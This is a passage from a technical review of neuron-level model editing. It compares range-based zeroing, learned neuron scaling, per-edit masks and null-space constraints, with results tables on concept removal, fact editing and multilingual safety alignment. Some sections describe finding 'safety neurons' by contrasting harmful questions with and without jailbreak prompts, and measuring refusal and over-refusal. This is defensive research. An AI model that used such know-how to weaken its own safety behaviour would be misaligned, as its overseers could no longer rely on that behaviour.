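| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.4% / 45.6% | 23.0% / 21.4% | 79.1% / 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.0% / 63.8% | 75.7% / 75.7% | 62.6% / 60.2% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 54.2% / 53.2% | 50.3% / 49.9% | 54.3% / 54.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 69.9% / 70.0% | 73.2% / 73.0% | 14.5% / 13.3% |

The largest clear loss was on ARC, where Llama-2's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 41.7%. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether such losses came from switching off heads or from using only Alpaca to preserve general ability.

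## Can shared units be edited instead of excluded?

An exclusion filter either leaves a shared unit alone or lets the whole unit change. Gentler methods change a unit only when its activation lies in a certain range, scale it by a learned amount, choose a different set of units for each edit, or restrict a weight change so that ordinary inputs give almost the same outputs as before.

### Changing a unit only within a range

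Suppose a neuron's activation is about 6 on sports news and about 2 on business news. Zeroing it only when the activation is close to 6 would remove its contribution to sports and leave business alone. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, developed this idea into a method called NeuronLens. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the model's hidden state, not feed-forward neurons. For each coordinate, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activation on the target concept. They then zero the activation only when it lies between

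μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ

If the activations follow a normal distribution, this range contains almost 99% of those for the target concept. In Llama-3.2-3B they come close to one. To spare another concept, though, the edit also needs that concept's activations to lie mostly outside the range. If the two concepts have the same σ and their means are d standard deviations apart, the edit also zeroes this share of the other concept's activations:

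Φ(2.5 − d) − Φ(−2.5 − d)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The share is 93% for d = 1, 69% for d = 2 and 31% for d = 3, and it falls below 1% only at about d = 5.

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as minimal, which describes BERT, a small, older model, better than Llama. They compared every pair of concepts in every coordinate. In BERT, 8% to 28% of the pairs overlapped by more than half, depending on the dataset. In Llama-3.2-3B, 48% of the pairs did so for types of encyclopedia article, 56% for news topics and 76% for emotions.

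The main test edited the 30% of coordinates in Llama's second-to-last layer that had the highest average absolute activation on the target concept. This ranking does not penalize coordinates for general use. The table compares zeroing those coordinates on every input with zeroing them only when their activations fall within the range. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy, and the unedited model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.0.

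| Dataset | Loss on target concept: always / in range | Loss on other concepts: always / in range | Perplexity: always / in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.4 / 93.5 | 66.0 / 48.4 | 12.8 / 8.0 |
| Emotions | 79.5 / 79.7 | 69.6 / 59.4 | 11.6 / 8.1 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 99.2 / 98.6 | 91.2 / 66.3 | 12.2 / 7.9 |

Editing within the range removed the target concept just as well and prevented most of the rise in perplexity, but the other concepts still lost about half their accuracy or more. The difference between these two effects was larger when Haider and colleagues replaced activations with their averages instead of zeroing them. On news topics, restricting the edit to the range reduced the rise in perplexity from more than 20 points to less than 0.5, but reduced the average accuracy loss on other topics only from 38 points to 33.

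This may be because the ranges come from the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to output a category name. Ordinary Wikipedia tokens might rarely produce values in these ranges, whatever their topic. If so, the ranges would partly identify the classification task instead of the concept.

A plain steering vector sometimes separated concepts better than range editing. Steering subtracts a multiple of the difference between the average activations for the target topic and for the others, and it applies to the whole hidden state. For two of the four news topics, steering removed 98% of the target accuracy and lowered accuracy on the other topics by 1 and 3 points, compared with 34 and 39 points for range editing in the same layer. For another topic, however, steering removed only 3% of the target accuracy, and it raised perplexity more than range editing did for all four.

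Ranges can also help with sparse autoencoder features, which are not always monosemantic. In Gemma-2-2B, Haider and colleagues selected 59 features per concept from a dictionary of about 65,000. Zeroing them completely raised perplexity by 6.2, while zeroing them only within their ranges raised it by 0.3. Using ranges also reduced the average loss on other concepts from 17.5 points to 9.8, with a similar effect on the target concept. Fereidouni and colleagues likewise found that features work better as targets when the edit takes their strength into account.

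Range editing is most useful when an edit needs so many units that excluding the shared ones would leave too few. In GPT-2, zeroing whole coordinates caused a sudden collapse once the edit covered more than half of them, whereas the damage from range editing grew gradually all the way to 100%. But Haider and colleagues did not compare their method with an exclusion filter, which might have prevented much of the same damage. Range editing also has to check each activation while the model runs, so a developer can't store the edit simply by rescaling the weights.

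### Learning how much to scale each neuron

*NeuronTune* scales selected feed-forward neurons on every input and learns a separate scaling factor for each neuron. To find safety neurons, it compares each neuron's activation on a harmful question with and without a jailbreak prompt, then uses integrated gradients between the two values to estimate the neuron's effect on the probability of a safe answer. It finds utility neurons similarly, using good answers to harmless questions. The highest-scoring neurons of both kinds receive scaling factors, and the original weights stay fixed.

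The factors come from meta-learning, which looks for starting values that work well after a little further training. In each round, the method copies the current factors and trains the copy on some safety and utility examples. It then tests the copy on different examples, using

loss = λ × safety loss + (1 − λ) × utility loss

Finally, it adjusts the original factors in the direction that lowers this loss.

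A neuron on both lists gets a compromise. As a simple illustration, suppose safety would be best with a factor of 1.8 and ordinary text with a factor of 1, which leaves the neuron unchanged. If ordinary text is k times as sensitive to the factor s, the combined loss could be

(s − 1.8)² + k(s − 1)²

This is lowest at s = (1.8 + k)/(1 + k), which is 1.4 for k = 1 and 1.07 for k = 10. Training would therefore leave a neuron almost unchanged if editing it would greatly affect the model's performance on ordinary text, but would still edit a neuron if the effect would be small. An exclusion filter based on activation frequency can't make this distinction.

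*NeuronTune* reports that the scaling factors of shared neurons typically end up close to 1, but doesn't give their values. If so, the method leaves these neurons almost unchanged, much as excluding them would. There were also few shared neurons, at most 104 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If that number is for the longest lists, of 2,000 neurons each, about 5% of each list was shared, whereas two random lists of that length would share about nine neurons. Excluding the shared neurons would probably have made little difference, so these results are weak evidence for editing them instead.

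The next table shows the effect of the whole method. SafeEdit contains harmful questions with jailbreak prompts, and Alpaca contains everyday instructions. Entropy measures how varied the model's words are, and repetitive text typically has low entropy.

| Model | SafeEdit refusals: before / after | Alpaca refusals: before / after | Entropy on Alpaca, in bits: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38.6% / 91.6% | 1% / 1% | 5.7 / 5.1 |
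| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8% / 49.7% | 2% / 3% | 6.1 / 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.9% / 53.1% | 3% / 2% | 6.3 / 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 15.0% / 65.0% | 2% / 4% | 6.6 / 6.4 |

Refusals of harmful requests rose greatly, though Llama-3.1 still failed to refuse half of them. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.9%. Over-refusal stayed low on Alpaca, but this is an easy test because everyday instructions seldom look dangerous.

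Learning the factors mattered. Without that step, Llama-3.1 refused 93.7% of harmful requests, but its entropy on Alpaca fell to 2.1 bits. *NeuronTune* reports no comparison with ordinary training on the same two losses, so this doesn't show that meta-learning is necessary.

Scaling more utility neurons gave little protection when the edit also included many safety neurons. With 500 utility neurons, going from 500 to 2,000 safety neurons increased refusals on SafeEdit from 41% to 84% and lowered entropy on Alpaca from 6.1 to 4.3 bits. Tripling the utility neurons to 1,500 left entropy at 4.3 bits and lowered refusals to 78%.

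### Choosing neurons for each edit

Some developers want to correct thousands of facts one after another, such as changing the year of the next Olympic Games from 2024 to 2028. Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Edit Less, Achieve More* (NeurIPS 2025), choose a new set of feed-forward neurons for every edit. Their method, Neuron-specific Masked Knowledge Editing (NMKE), measures importance by adding an amplified copy of a neuron's output to the residual stream:

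importance = log p(answer with the extra output) − log p(answer without it)

The method then gives each neuron two scores. The general score counts the prompts on which the neuron's importance is positive, and the specific score is its highest importance on any one prompt. The method edits a neuron if either score is high enough. When importance is spread evenly over many neurons, the method lowers its thresholds and edits more of them.

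The method therefore edits general neurons instead of sparing them. Its mask is also less sparse than the name suggests. It edits layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and selects about 6,100 to 7,300 of the 14,336 neurons in each, or 42% to 51%.

Liu, Sun and colleagues call a neuron knowledge-general if it responds consistently to similar prompts. This sense of "general" is narrower than the one in "general-purpose unit", because a neuron that responds to every wording of the Olympics question could qualify even if it is inactive on most other text.

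In a separate experiment on Llama-2-7B, however, deleting the top ten neurons that mattered in each of four biology and chemistry tests lowered accuracy in college biology from 37.5% to 4.2%, and the model began to answer with brackets and stray symbols. Deleting ten or fifty neurons specific to college biology lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6 points.

Editing such neurons can still be safe because NMKE adds a vector to each selected neuron's output vector instead of deleting the neuron, so much of what the neuron contributed before remains. The next table compares NMKE with the method it builds on, AlphaEdit, which updates whole layers. Both edited facts from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives NMKE's result first, then AlphaEdit's.

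| Measure | After 3,000 edits | After 5,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Successful edits | 92% / 17% | 86% / 2% |
| Correct answers on unrelated facts | 68% / 2% | 59% / 0% |
| MMLU | 59% / 26% | 53% / 27% |
| GSM8K | 64% / 0% | 40% / 0% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 26% / 0% | 24% / 0% |

NMKE preserved far more ability, but damage still accumulated, especially in mathematics. Its advantage also depends on the model. After 2,000 edits, NMKE's success rate was 90% in GPT2-XL, compared with 89% for AlphaEdit, and 96% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 92% for AlphaEdit.

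Liu, Sun and colleagues also edited only the general neurons or only the specific ones, which comes close to testing exclusion directly. After 2,000 edits, MMLU accuracy was 61% to 62% whether they edited either group alone or both together. Editing only the general neurons preserved unrelated facts and coding ability best. Sparing the general neurons therefore brought no visible benefit in this test. However, the groups overlap, so editing only the specific neurons still changed some general ones.

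It is less clear that the choice of neurons explains the gain over AlphaEdit. NMKE moved the weights of layer 8 less than half as far as AlphaEdit did, which could also explain the gain, and the paper doesn't test a random mask of the same size. Leaving some neurons completely untouched does seem to matter. Scaling every neuron's update by the neuron's importance, instead of using a yes-or-no mask, gave 19% accuracy on unrelated facts after 2,000 edits, compared with 74% for the standard mask in the same test.

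### Holding ordinary outputs still

AlphaEdit limits damage with a *null-space constraint*, which restricts how the weights may change instead of which units may change. Let each row of X be one of a layer's inputs on the reference set, and let W be the layer's weights. A change ΔW leaves every reference output exactly as it was if

X(W + ΔW) = XW, which requires XΔW = 0

The changes that satisfy this condition form the null space of X. To turn any desired change G into one of them, a researcher can project it:

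ΔW = (I − VVᵀ)G

The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one that span the reference inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The projection removes the part of G that would change the response to the reference inputs. A neuron that is active on every ordinary token can then still change its response to the target.

Suppose a layer has three input coordinates, and the third is zero in every reference input. To raise the output for the target input (2, 1, 1) by 3, a researcher can add 3 to the third weight, which leaves all reference outputs unchanged. But if the target input is (2, 1, 0.1), the third weight must rise by 30. The output for an ordinary input that was missing from the reference set and has a third coordinate of 0.5 would then shift by 15. Requiring reference outputs to stay the same works best when the target inputs differ clearly from everything in the reference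 set and that set covers all the uses that matter. If the reference inputs span every direction, keeping their outputs exactly the same allows no edit.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, use a softer version. Many models refuse harmful requests in English but answer the same requests in languages with less training data, such as Bengali. The researchers select feed-forward neurons that are much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They then change the neurons' input weights so that harmful prompts in other languages produce activations closer to those for English. The change minimises

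‖X_T ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_R ΔW‖² + δ‖ΔW‖²

X_T holds the inputs from harmful prompts, X_R holds those from harmless ones, and D is the gap between the current and desired activations. The γ term penalises changes on harmless prompts, and the δ term discourages large changes to the weights. Limiting the rank of ΔW restricts the change to a few directions. The best ΔW has an exact formula, so the method needs no gradient training.

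The γ term resembles a frequency penalty on directions instead of units. For a single direction, let a be the total squared size of the harmful inputs along it and b the same total for the harmless ones. Without the rank limit, and if the directions are independent, the edit achieves this share of the desired change:

a / (a + γb + δ)

With γ = 10 and a negligible δ, the share is 9% when a and b are equal and 91% when b is a hundredth of a. The edit therefore avoids directions that harmless prompts use heavily, even within a neuron it changes.

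The table shows results for some of the models. It reports harmful answers as a share of 313 requests in each of eight languages. MGSM and M-MMLU are multilingual tests of mathematics and knowledge, respectively.

| Model | Harmful answers: before / after | MGSM: before / after | M-MMLU: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3% / 17.5% | 18.6% / 18.4% | 26.5% / 27.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7% / 6.5% | 32.8% / 32.8% | 37.1% / 37.0% |
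| Qwen2-0.5B | 60.9% / 47.7% | 7.8% / 5.3% | 32.7% / 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7% / 8.9% | 31.0% / 30.9% | 47.2% / 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3% / 5.0% | 32.0% / 31.6% | 49.4% / 49.2% |

Harmful answers fell in every model with little loss of general ability, though the researchers did not measure over-refusal. The benefit varied by language, and harmful answers in Hebrew became slightly more common in both Llama models. When a probe was used to choose the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B instead, the model gave 14.9% harmful answers and scored 17.7% on MGSM. The choice of neurons may matter less when the change itself is constrained.

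The choice of reference data mattered much more. Liang, Wang and Wang normally combine two sets, which they call UtilityAnchor and Regular but do not define. They repeated the edit of Llama-3.2-1B with each set alone.

| Reference data | Harmful answers | MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Both sets | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Regular only | 17.3% | 11.0% |
| UtilityAnchor only | 68.6% | 0.1% |

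With Regular alone, the edit improved safety just as much, but the model lost about 40% of its mathematical accuracy. With UtilityAnchor alone, the edit made the model much less safe and destroyed its mathematical ability. A likely cause is that UtilityAnchor covers too few directions, so the formula can make large changes in the others. Liang, Wang and Wang instead attribute the failure to too much emphasis on preserving harmless behaviour. That is less likely, because it would produce a weak edit and leave mathematical ability intact, whereas these results look like general damage.

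AlphaEdit's collapse after thousands of edits suggests another limit. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute it to a projection that stays fixed while the model changes. Editing one layer alters the inputs to later layers, so those inputs may no longer lie in the directions that the projection protects.

A mask can also break the constraint. Suppose two neurons are always equally active on reference text, and a projected edit adds a vector to one neuron's output and subtracts the same vector from the other's. The two changes cancel on that text, but if a mask removes only one of them, the other still alters the network's output. NMKE applies a mask to AlphaEdit's updates and still preserved ability much better than AlphaEdit alone, so preserving ability over thousands of edits must depend on more than exact cancellation on the reference set.

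### When is exclusion the better choice?

Of these experiments, only those with the NMKE variants compare editing shared units with excluding them. The table is therefore a judgement based on how each method works and where it failed.

| Approach | Better than exclusion when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Editing within a range | The unit has clearly different activations for the target | Related concepts often fall in the same range |
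| Learned scaling | There are good training examples of both target and ordinary behaviour | Shared units may barely change |
| A new mask for each edit | Many small corrections must use the same neurons | Damage accumulates |
| Null-space constraint | Target inputs use directions that ordinary inputs do not | Gaps in the reference set leave abilities unprotected |
| Editing only flagged inputs | A detector can recognise the target reliably | Missed inputs receive no edit |

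Exclusion remains the simplest choice when enough specific units are left to produce the effect. It is also safer for deletion and permanent clamping.

The last row describes edits like Tripwire's clamp with its detector and the dynamic guardrails of Muhamed and colleagues. These edits can change shared units drastically because most ordinary inputs never trigger them. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of ordinary requests and the edit lowers accuracy on those by 30 points, average accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. Some users can lose much more than the average, though, since a biology student's questions are more likely than a historian's to trigger an edit against bioweapons.

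A detector can also separate concepts better than a range on each unit, because it combines evidence across units. Suppose two concepts differ by two standard deviations in each of nine independent coordinates. A range edit would zero 69% of the other concept's activations in each coordinate. A detector that sums all nine coordinates would separate the concepts by six standard deviations. With a threshold halfway between them, it would wrongly flag about 0.1% of the other concept's inputs.

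A developer can build learned scaling factors and null-space edits into the weights, which makes them harder to remove than a detector. Detection also gets harder as the number of edits grows. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested NMKE, which edits shared neurons directly, alongside WISE, which stores new facts in separate parameters and uses a router to decide when to consult them. WISE's success rate on ZsRE fell from 83% after ten edits to 37% after 2,000, when NMKE's was still 94%.
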